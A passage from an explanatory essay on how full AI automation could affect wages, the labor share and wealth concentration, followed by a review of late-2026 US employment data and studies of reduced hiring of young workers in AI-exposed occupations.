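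These results assume that some tasks always remain. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In another of the model's scenarios, machines take over most tasks quickly but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse at first and start to recover only around the ninth year, once capital has caught up with automation.

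In Restrepo's model, the speed of the fall depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, employers automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and companies are waiting for better software, a breakthrough can replace workers at once. The last people who can do an essential task may earn a large premium until machines can do it, and then their pay drops suddenly.

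Thompson and colleagues think that slow growth in compute could delay all this for a long time, because chips are improving more slowly and many tasks cost far more to automate than to leave to people. They cite a study of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But Epoch AI estimates that the price of having AI do a task has been falling much faster than that. The estimate doesn't include the cost of fitting AI into a workplace, but it makes a long delay seem less likely for work done on a computer.

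### Why other models disagree

Nordhaus gets the most cheerful result. In the simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, wage growth reaches 200% a year by year 80, although nearly all income goes to capital. Wages triple every year because workers remain partly irreplaceable. With a constant elasticity σ between labor and ever-improving capital, the wage is proportional to

(*Y* / *L*)^(1/σ)

where *Y* / *L* is output per worker. At an elasticity of 1.25, wages grow 80% as fast as output. If output per worker rises a thousandfold, the wage rises about 250-fold, while a labor share of 60% falls to 15%. At an elasticity of 10, the same growth in output only doubles the wage. When machines are perfect substitutes, the exponent is zero and the wage doesn't grow at all, as in Restrepo's model.

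*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) likewise finds that wages can rise while the labor share falls, as long as labor and AI complement each other enough, but that wages fall if AI is a perfect substitute for labor.

Korinek and Suh describe a case in which wages soar even though machines can do all work. If machines also do research, every unit of capital or labor becomes more productive. Workers who earn no more than a machine could then still become rich, because a machine would earn so much. But they think a fixed supply of minerals, energy or other resources would eventually limit growth.

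These limits drive most of the pessimistic forecasts. Barnett treats AGI as a huge increase in the number of workers. Suppose labor receives 60% of income, capital 30% and land 10%, and the number of human and machine workers grows a thousandfold. If capital stays fixed, the wage falls by 94%. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage only halves, because only land stays fixed. Productivity would then have to double to restore the original wage, which seems quite achievable if machines do research.

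Barnett accepts that better technology could raise wages for many years, but expects this to end because technology has physical limits. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. After progress stops, adding machines would keep pushing wages down. In the past, wages couldn't stay below what workers needed to survive, because the population would shrink if they did. If machines can replace people, the lower limit is what a machine costs to run, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

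The same problem arises long before anyone reaches physical limits if investment adds machines faster than technology makes land more productive. When Korinek and Suh assume that a fixed resource receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in their most gradual scenario. After 25 years, people earn no more than the machines that could replace them.

In an essay for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson also wrote that if machines took over every task, most people would be unable to live on their wages, though they might work for other reasons. He expected the owners of real estate to grow rich, and imagined billions of tiny robots in a single skyscraper, paying rents that most people could not afford. Workers in Restrepo's model avoid this because it has no scarce land, so machines can't outbid them for housing.

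Investment can make workers poorer even without a shortage of land. In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues model an economy in which smart machines can, under certain conditions, leave people unable to buy what the machines produce and make everyone worse off in the long run. According to The Journalist's Resource, the model has two inputs, capital and code, and two kinds of workers, low-tech and high-tech.

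Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda's *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization* (2018) shows how this can happen in a simpler model. People work when young and live on their savings when old. They can invest in machines that workers use, such as trucks, or in robots that need no workers. When robots improve, savers move money out of trucks and into robots until both earn the same return. The remaining workers have fewer trucks, so they produce less and earn less.

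If a third of income in the part of the economy that uses workers goes to the owners of trucks and similar machines, doubling the productivity of robots cuts the amount of those machines per worker by 65% and the wage by 29%. People who have already earned their wages gain, since their savings bring in more. Later generations also get better returns, but they have less to save and are worse off unless they save more than half their pay. A tax on retirees' capital income could fund payments to young workers large enough to leave every generation better off.

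These results depend on the assumptions. In *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) find that better robots are more likely to do harm when people save little and when the goods that robots make are close substitutes for other goods. In some versions of their model, a small improvement hurts later generations but a large one helps them. This problem can't arise in Restrepo's model because workers don't depend on any other capital. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin's podcast episode about Restrepo's paper, Seth Benzell objected that wages could fall because investing in AI would pay better than investing in people.

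### Work that people want a person to do

Some work may be valuable because a person does it. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, raises the possibility that the "relational sector" will still be scarce. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose fans care about human struggle and achievement, which a faster robot would not provide.

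Some work could remain for humans as long as people agree that only a person can do it. Benzell's example is a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. Andrey Fradkin, his cohost, could easily imagine a virtual priest collecting the coins. Benzell replied that a human rabbi would decide whether that counted.

Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society reserves for people, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. They see two ways machines could still take these jobs. If AI judges were clearly fairer than human ones, refusing to use them might become hard to defend. And people might be unable to tell a robot priest from a human one, particularly if the robot made a few deliberate mistakes.

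Even a small amount of such work could support high wages if spending on it grew as fast as the economy. Suppose output per person is $100,000 a year and grows a hundredfold, to $10 million. If people spent just 1% of that on human services, they would spend $100,000 per person, which equals the economy's entire original output. But if they want only so many concerts and counseling sessions, spending may grow much more slowly than output. Wages would therefore depend more on the share of income that very rich people spent on human services than on whether they wanted any at all.

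These jobs would raise wages generally only if enough people could do them. If a tenth of workers earned $500 an hour as performers while everyone else competed with machines for $50, many would try to become performers, and those who succeeded would push down the pay. If few had the talent, the performers would stay rich and the others would still earn $50. Korinek and Suh's equations roughly imply that, with 99 units of capital per worker, labor as a whole would stay scarcer than machines if people kept just over 1% of tasks. With nine units per worker, they would need to keep more than 10%.

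These thresholds apply only if the reserved tasks are hard to do without. Thompson and colleagues describe an economy in which machines can't fully replace people in some tasks, yet output grows without limit because other tasks expand. In this economy, an extra hour of human work never becomes extremely valuable. Athletes, for example, could be irreplaceable without getting much richer as the economy grows.

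### Unemployment, low pay or good pay

Almost nobody is unemployed in these models, because wages fall until everyone who wants a job can get one. Real labor markets have minimum wages, and people can often live on benefits or savings. If the market value of an hour's work fell to $5 and the legal minimum were $15, employers wouldn't hire, and people looking for work would be unemployed. Without a minimum wage, some people would work for $5, while others would stop looking for a job and no longer be counted as unemployed. Whether Vinge's "true technological unemployment" appeared in the statistics would therefore depend partly on the law, even if machines reduced the demand for labor by the same amount in both cases.

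The best-supported prediction is that labor's share of income would be much smaller. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that this holds in several kinds of models of full automation. The main exception would be if people continued to prefer human work enough to spend a steady share of their money on it.

Forecasts of the wage itself vary far more. Benzell gave about a 70% chance, and Fradkin about 80%, that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI than today. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125. None of these numbers comes from a model. Barnett has good reason to worry about the distant future because some resources are fixed, but wages would fall below subsistence by 2045 only if machines also multiplied much faster than the capital and technology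 that make workers productive. If research keeps raising productivity, it is quite plausible that workers will be paid well even if they receive a tiny share of total income, though pay could fall sharply first.

Good pay wouldn't restore workers' importance to the economy. In the example with 100 workers on $50 an hour, a general strike would at first cut output by half. After compute had grown a hundredfold, the same strike would cut output by 1%. Restrepo's title refers to this idea that "we would not be missed" if people stopped working.

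## Whether the gains would go to owners instead of workers

If human work added only 1% to output, the other 99% would go to the owners of machines, land and other capital. These owners would differ from the elite Vinge predicted, which was a shrinking group of people doing the valuable work. Most later models of full automation imply that an elite would collect most of the income because of what it owns, whether or not its members work.

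Owners replace highly skilled workers as the elite when machines can do the last work that requires a scarce skill. Suppose a drug company earns $100 million a year from designs that machines nearly finish but only five chemists can complete. The designs are worthless without the chemists, so they can bargain for a large part of the $100 million. Once a machine can complete a design for $1,000, no chemist can charge more than that. The chemists' share then goes to the company's owners, or to its customers if rivals can use the same machine.

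A few workers might stay rich even then. The economist Philip Trammell points out in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that labor might keep a noticeable share of income only because of a few top entertainers. Vinge's elite would then consist of performers.

So far, top incomes may have risen more because of high pay than because of ownership. In LPE Project's *Are the rich rentiers or superordinate workers*, the legal scholar Daniel Markovits argues that the shift of income from labor to capital is much too small to explain the rise, and that most of it came from a shift in labor income from middle-class workers to highly paid ones. The critics he was answering reply in LPE Project's *Labor vs capital continuing the meritocracy trap debate* that his argument is largely persuasive for professionals but not for the very richest. They doubt that a health-care executive's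 $50 million is labor income just because the executive works 80 hours a week.

### What a falling labor share would do to different households

American wealth is much more concentrated than American wages. The top 1% of earners received 12.4% of wages in 2023, but the richest 1% of households held 32.5% of household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, according to *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026). The next 9% held 36.4%, the next 40% held 28.8%, and the bottom half held 2.3%. Stock ownership is even more concentrated. The top 1% own about 51% of stocks and mutual funds, and FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* shows that the bottom half own 1.1%.

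About 55% of families had a retirement account in 2025, with a median balance of $106,000, according to Money Talks News' *Americans 75 and Older Saw Their Net Worth Jump 37%*. The average household's wealth is roughly $1.36 million, as implied by the Federal Reserve data in Osmonbekov's *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (2026). A household with only the median retirement balance therefore owns about 8% as much as the average household.

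The table shows what this means in an economy that produces $100,000 of income per household. The first two households earn the average wage, and every dollar of wealth earns the same return.

| Labor share | Household with no capital | Household with a $106,000 pension | Average top-1% household, from capital alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $60,000 | $63,200 | $1.3 million |
| 45% | $45,000 | $49,400 | $1.8 million |
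| 5% | $5,000 | $12,600 | $3.1 million |

The pension offsets only a small part of the lost wages. At a labor share of 5%, total income would have to grow twelvefold before the household with no capital earned $60,000 again, and fivefold before the household with the pension regained its original income. If total income grew fiftyfold, the household with no capital would earn $250,000 and the top household about $154 million. A collapsing labor share could therefore leave workers poor or rich, depending on growth, but the income gap would widen either way.

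Some kinds of wealth would gain more than others. If shareholders received all the capital income in the last row and the pension were entirely in shares, the second household would have about $26,000 instead of $12,600.

The recent rise in wealth at the top is not in itself a sign of automation. Households in the top 0.1% own an average of about $204 million, which is 7.7 times the average for the rest of the top 1%, up from 6.2 times at the end of 2019. The economist Eric Zwick told Osmonbekov that the increase looked more like the result of specific economic shocks than of a deep structural change. The Fed's method assumes that every group holds the same mix of stocks, so it can't show whether the richest own more AI shares. Share prices can also fall, and Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end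 of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom.

### Whether a small stake would be enough

Robin Hanson was fairly relaxed about the gains going to owners. In his essay for IEEE Spectrum, he expected the wealth of people who own real estate, or businesses that build or supply machines, to grow about as fast as the economy, with similarly high interest rates. He thought "any small part of this wealth" should then let people live comfortably somewhere.

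A $106,000 pension brings in $5,300 a year at a 5% return and $53,000 at a 50% return. At the higher return, a family could spend half the income and the pension would still grow by 25% a year. So Hanson's claim is reasonable for a family that already has a pension and can earn the returns he expected.

Many families have much less. The median net worth of the poorest quarter of American households was $1,700 in 2025, according to Money Talks News' *Americans’ Wealth and Income Are Up, but Credit Card Debt Is Too*. Even at a 50% annual return, that would earn only $850 in the first year. It would grow to about $98,000 in ten years if left alone, but a family without wages would have to spend it long before then. Hanson's "somewhere" also matters because he expected machines to bid up rents in the densest places beyond what most people could pay.

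### Why wealth could keep concentrating

The most discussed argument that inequality would grow without limit is in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

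In the past, the accumulation of capital has limited itself. Trammell and Patel compare it to digging wells in a desert. The owner of an oasis can get rich by selling water, but if all the owners keep digging wells, the price eventually falls by a larger proportion than the quantity rises, and their combined income drops. Machines have followed this pattern because they needed workers to operate them. As machines became plentiful, returns on them fell and wages rose. Full automation would remove this limit, because another robot would be useful even if nobody were free to operate it.

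Income would then be distributed roughly as wealth is. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares. The highest figure on record for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect shares to gain far more than ordinary houses, which make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans and contribute nothing to making robots or computers.

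Differences in saving and returns would then widen the gap. Suppose one family has $100 million, earns 20% a year and saves 90% of it, so its wealth grows by 18% a year. Another has $100,000, earns 15% and saves half, so its wealth grows by 7.5%. After 50 years the second family has about $3.7 million, but the first has gone from 1,000 times as rich to over 100,000 times as rich.

Great fortunes have often shrunk because heirs spent them or new entrepreneurs overtook them. Trammell and Patel expect trusts to restrain the heirs and machines to replace the entrepreneurs. They also think the best investments will increasingly be closed to ordinary savers. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. Their example was Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which nobody could buy through a workplace pension. Musk's rocket and AI company SpaceX did list on the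 stock market in June 2026, but early owners had already made enormous gains by then. The listing made Musk the first trillionaire, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*.

The economist Brian Albrecht replies that capital's share of income could rise a long way without reaching 100%. People add machines only while the return covers depreciation and rewards them for waiting. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) suggests that AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because better hardware replaces it. If savers also want a 3% return, a new machine has to earn 33% a year. If the return fell below that, investment would only replace old machines, and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

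This is a good reason to doubt that inequality would grow forever. The change could still be large, since an 80% capital share would leave the average worker in the table with $20,000. A robot that could build a copy of itself in a year would also easily meet Albrecht's condition, at least until land, energy or materials ran short.

Other critics attack the assumption that people would still own the capital. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but objects that one unstated premise is that AI systems don't acquire property. If wealth ends up with whoever saves most and invests best, and AI systems are allowed to own property, they should end up with nearly all of it. Trammell and Patel's own argument seems to imply this.

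Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, doubts in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that today's property law would survive such a change. He also asks why it would matter who owned the robots if they could meet every material desire. Ownership would matter a great deal to someone with no wage or savings, because somebody would still have to decide to give that person the goods. But Thompson and Mowshowitz are right that everyone could live comfortably even with extreme inequality. The stronger worry, which Mowshowitz shares, is that people with enough wealth can buy political power.

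### Where the income from AI has gone so far

By late 2026 Nvidia, which designs AI chips, was making far more money than the companies that train the best-known models. It had a net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, Fortune reported in November. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for OpenAI. The measures of profit differ, but roughly, Nvidia kept 56 cents of each dollar of revenue, while Anthropic lost 3 cents and OpenAI lost $1.09.

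Nvidia's revenue was more than four times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, so most of it can't have come from those two companies' customers. Much of it came from large technology companies building data centers in the hope of future sales. Nvidia's profit is therefore weak evidence that owners are already collecting income that workers used to earn.

Trammell and Patel note that most of the profit from a new technology has usually gone to the owners of whatever it has to be combined with, not to its developers. For AI, chips are now the scarce input. If rival chips become plentiful, the advantage could pass to the owners of power stations or land, to the AI companies, or to their customers.

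How much of the saving reaches customers depends on competition. If a valuation report costs $400 when people write it and $20 when AI does, a company with the only suitable AI could charge $390 and keep nearly all of the saving. If several companies have equally good AI, the price falls toward $20 and the customer saves nearly $380. The steep fall in the price of AI tasks suggests that customers are already getting much of the benefit. But the people who used to write the reports lose their wages and gain only as customers. Part of the $20 that customers still pay goes to the owners of chips, buildings and land.

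Competition is unlikely to leave owners with nothing because of Albrecht's hurdle, since savers would stop paying for new machines long before the machines earned nothing. The economist Garett Jones describes a world in which capital becomes so abundant that it is free, like air, and its share of income falls to zero, but Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) calls this a thought experiment and not a prediction.

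### What the main remedies would change

A basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would prevent poverty but do little to change who owns the machines. In the last row of the table, a 20% tax on capital income would fund a payment of $19,000 to every household. The household with no capital would have $24,000 instead of $5,000, while the average top household would still keep about $2.5 million. If total income had grown fiftyfold, a 1% tax would fund a payment of $47,500 to everyone, which is why Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax could support everybody. He is less sure that voters could impose one after they had lost their economic importance.

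Public ownership stakes would move households from the first column of the table toward the second. Giving every American household $106,000 of capital would take about $14.5 trillion, or 8% of all household wealth. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes starting modestly, by making more people eligible for existing government-backed investment accounts and allowing those accounts, which can now hold only index funds, to hold stakes in AI companies. It reserves basic income and public wealth funds for unprecedented unemployment. A family that had to sell its shares to pay the rent would soon be back in the first column, so a fund that paid out only its returns would protect people for longer.

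Neither policy would stop the largest fortunes from growing faster than the rest. To prevent that, Trammell and Patel recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. A flat tax on consumption would discourage saving less than a capital tax would, but they say it would still let ownership become completely concentrated. They also think countries would have to act together, because robot factories could be built anywhere. If capital earned 100% a year, an investor who sent all new investment to a low-tax country could have more than twice as much capital there as in the high-tax one within a year. At 5%, that would take about a decade.

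Albrecht objects that even a worldwide tax would hurt workers, because savers can avoid it by saving less. If savers require a 5% return after tax and the tax takes half, machines have to earn 10% before tax. Companies then buy fewer machines, and workers who depend on those machines produce and earn less. This objection is serious while most jobs still need people, but it weakens as automation nears completion, because in Restrepo's model additional compute eventually stops raising wages.

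## What employment data show so far

By late 2026, machines had not displaced workers in large numbers in the United States. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*. New claims for unemployment benefits had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years, and there were 1.09 job openings for every unemployed person. But young people were finding it very hard to get hired, and economists disagree about whether AI is one of the reasons.

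### The American labor market in late 2026

Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November, although economists had expected them to add about 90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). The biggest cuts were in hotels, restaurants and bars (26,000), transportation and warehousing (13,000) and government (12,000). Much of this is physical work that AI could not yet do.

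A single month's figure means little. Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* (2026) reports that the payroll company ADP, which counts jobs differently, found that the economy gained 76,000 jobs in November. The government also cut its estimate of September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000.

The low unemployment rate partly reflects a smaller workforce. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* reports that the labor force shrank by 178,000 people in November and by about 1.04 million over the year. The participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, fell to 61.8%. The unemployment rate would not count any workers who stopped looking for a job because machines had taken theirs.

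About 6.9 million people were unemployed in a labor force of 170.5 million. If all 1.04 million people missing from the labor force had stayed in it without finding work, the unemployment rate would have been about 4.6%, roughly the same as a year earlier. Economists point to retirements and tighter immigration, so most of them probably didn't leave for lack of jobs. The number of people outside the labor force who said they wanted a job also fell by 547,000 in November.

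A smaller workforce also reduces the number of new jobs needed to keep up with the working-age population. Economists estimate that between zero and 40,000 a month are now enough, compared with more than 150,000 in 2024. Slow job growth is therefore weaker evidence of technological unemployment than it would have been then.

Pay did worse than employment, with hourly wages rising by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Machines can lower wages without causing unemployment, as happened to the handloom weavers, but inflation can also lower real wages, so the fall in real wages alone doesn't show that AI is responsible.

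### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. It also estimated that data centers had raised construction employment by 319,000 jobs above the industry's trend since 2022. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) warns against subtracting one number from the other to get AI's net effect. The layoff figure counts announced layoffs, some of which companies may not have carried out, and leaves out jobs they stopped filling. The construction figure is measured against a trend, and many of those jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

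The layoff count is also small, averaging about 5,000 a month, while American employers laid off 1.6 million people in October 2026. Even if the true number were ten times as high, AI would account for only about 3% of layoffs.

Employers' stated reasons for layoffs are poor evidence because companies choose how to explain them. A company may blame AI rather than weak sales to look efficient to investors, or avoid mentioning AI because it would anger staff. When Amazon cut 14,000 jobs in 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the cuts were "not even really AI driven", though a few months earlier he had predicted that AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce. Egan (2025), in *Why the Goldman Sachs CEO isn’t buying the AI jobs freakout*, also reports that companies blamed AI for 17,375 announced cuts in the first nine months of 2025 and unspecified "technological updates" for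 another 20,219, some of which may also have involved AI.

Monthly counts of AI-related job cuts are too erratic to measure AI's effect on employment. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 such cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. The 97% drop from May to October and the rebound in November are too large and too quick to reflect changes in AI's ability to replace workers. A few large announcements, or a change in what executives find convenient to say, can explain them.

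Surveys that cover employers whether or not they announced layoffs are more useful. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that 11% of those using AI had reduced their workforce in the past year, compared with 12% of those not using it. Among the AI users that had cut staff, 9% called AI a major reason and another 24% a minor one. So AI was a major reason for staff cuts at about 1% of all the employers using it.

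The comparison could make AI's effect on employment look better than it is. Growing companies may be more likely to buy new technology, and 39% of the companies using AI had added staff. If those companies would have grown faster without AI, it could have reduced employment without making any of them shrink.

Goldman Sachs has tried to estimate this kind of hidden effect. According to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026), it calculates that AI lowers American job growth by about 25,000 a month where it replaces workers and adds about 9,000 where it helps them. The net reduction of 16,000 a month would come to 192,000 jobs a year, or about 0.1% of the labor force. Some occupations have done much worse. Another Goldman Sachs analysis, cited by Infobae, found that employment in American call centers was 39% below its trend.

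### Fewer jobs for young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP data on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It tracks the same companies from January 2021 to June 2026 so that new ADP clients don't distort the trend.

The economists sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do, based on GPT-4's ratings of each occupation's tasks. Slides by Chandar (2026) list proofreaders, computer programmers and translators among the most exposed, and athletes and bus mechanics among the least. The economists then compared employment in the five groups since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

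The study found no widespread job losses across all ages. Employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three, a decline of about 19% in the exposed groups relative to the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

By a simple comparison, the gap widened by four percentage points in eleven months, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. That is slower growth than the headlines suggest. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a decline of 13% in its first version, in August 2025, and 16% that November, but both figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each company, so they are not directly comparable with the 19%.

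The gap can also exaggerate how many jobs young people have lost. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in a comparison group of other occupations, and ten of the first group choose to become home health aides instead of programmers. The exposed group falls to 90 and the comparison group rises to 110, a gap of 18%, although everyone still has a job. Each person who switches counts twice, once as a loss for the exposed group and once as a gain for the comparison group.

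Switching probably explains part of the real gap, since total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%. But employment at all ages grew by 6%, so young people still fell behind. Even those who found other jobs may be worse off if those jobs pay less or offer little chance of advancement.

Companies created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs, voluntarily or otherwise, fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so almost none of the gap would appear in layoff counts. A young programmer who already had a job was no more likely to leave or lose it than before, but someone applying for a first job had fewer chances.

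The way people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task entirely or works on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors found that employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations where users handed over tasks more often, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation. Working with the model had no clear effect on young workers' employment, but went with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40. The task model predicts this pattern if AI displaces some workers and makes others more productive.

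Some economists suggest that AI can replace codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they gain from experience. This could make new graduates easier to replace than experienced workers, because most of what they know is codified. The explanation is plausible, but much of the evidence for it disappears once the economists account for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees.

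Pay has changed much less than employment. Base salaries changed at similar rates in more and less exposed occupations, perhaps because employers are reluctant to cut them. The records don't include bonuses or shares, which make up a large part of pay in some of the most exposed jobs.

More recent data show that the decline has continued, but it now looks less specific to AI because employment of young women has also fallen in jobs that AI can hardly do. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated in October 2026, compares the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed. Over the latest year, employment of women aged 22 to 25 fell by 5.4% in the most exposed occupations and by 3.6% in the least exposed. Employment of men of the same age fell by 3.1% in the most exposed and rose by 1.1% in the least exposed. The least exposed fifth holds only 6.4%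 of the sample's workers, though, so its figures could easily change.

### Other reasons why companies might hire fewer young people

Several things besides AI changed around November 2022. The Federal Reserve had begun to raise interest rates that March. Technology companies had hired far more people than usual during the pandemic and were starting to cut back. A change in American tax law had stopped companies from deducting research costs, including software development, in the year they spent the money. Any of these could have hurt young programmers' job prospects even without ChatGPT.

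The tax change and the overhiring should have had their largest effect in the technology industry. But when Brynjolfsson and his coauthors excluded computer occupations, the decline for young workers was essentially unchanged, and when they excluded technology companies, it was only slightly smaller. So neither explanation can account for the whole pattern, though both may explain part of the decline among programmers.

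To test the other explanations, the economists compared occupations that each factor affected equally. For workers aged 22 to 25, the table shows how many percentage points lower employment growth was in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The first column uses companies with records since 2018, and the second uses a larger group with records since 2021.

| Differences between occupations that the estimate allows for | Companies since 2018 | Companies since 2021 |
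|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates make little difference to the gap, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. But the measure of sensitivity is based on interest-rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that make goods. It may miss the effect of high rates on a consulting firm or a startup.

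Education is a much bigger problem, because adjusting for it cuts the estimate by half or more. Something other than AI, such as worse schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates. Or AI may hurt graduates precisely because it is good at what they learned at university, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. The data can't separate these explanations. With all three adjustments, the 95% confidence interval for the 2018 estimate runs from a 19-point shortfall to a 3-point advantage for the exposed occupations.

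*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) gives two further reasons to suspect AI. The gap has grown beyond what a return to normal after the pandemic would produce, and it is largest where people use AI to automate tasks. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It later fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

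The timing still fits poorly with the AI explanation. Early versions of ChatGPT were unreliable, and companies could hardly have reorganized their hiring around them within months. The Stanford lab reports on its dashboard that, with the broadest set of adjustments, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain the earlier part. A comparison that begins in November 2022 therefore overstates AI's effect.

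A general slowdown in hiring could also hurt young people most, since many of them don't yet have a job. Exposed occupations rely more on new graduates, so they would employ fewer young workers even if every employer cut hiring equally. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors reply that the gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree, and that companies have cut hiring of young people in exposed jobs by more than a general slowdown would explain.

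It is less certain that the result holds outside ADP's clients. The economists compared their figures with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 in the survey, where it could have been zero. The gaps were similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differed in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs for young people grew faster than others in the survey data.

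Part of this disagreement comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Some young people may also have moved from the mostly larger companies in ADP's payroll sample to employers outside it. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that entry-level office work declined at these companies, but the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole country.

### Studies that find little or no effect

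Several studies have found almost no effect of AI on employment. They cover different people and measure different things from the payroll study, and some could have missed a decline that affected only young applicants.

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic compared the tasks AI could in principle do with those people were using Claude for at work, and found a wide gap. In computer and mathematical occupations, AI could feasibly help with 94% of tasks, but observed use covered 33%. If exposure measures are based on the assumption that companies already use AI wherever they can, they overstate how much AI should have affected employment by now.

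Massenkoff and McCrory then used a monthly government survey to compare unemployment rates in highly exposed occupations with those of other workers. They found no systematic increase in unemployment among the highly exposed workers since late 2022. A doubling from 3% to 6% would have been easy to see, but a much smaller rise could be indistinguishable from noise in the survey.

Unemployment is also a poor measure of how many people fail to get a first job in an exposed occupation. They may stay at university or take other work, and the survey can't assign an occupation to someone who has never had one. When Massenkoff and McCrory looked at hiring instead, they found that workers aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022. This result is in the same direction as the payroll study's, but it was barely statistically significant, and EconoTimes'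 *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) calls the evidence tentative.

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the mix of occupations across the American workforce. In 2025 Martha Gimbel and her colleagues compared how quickly the mix changed after ChatGPT's release and during the spread of computers and the internet. The recent change was only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and it had begun before ChatGPT was released. They concluded that AI had not noticeably disrupted the labor market as a whole.

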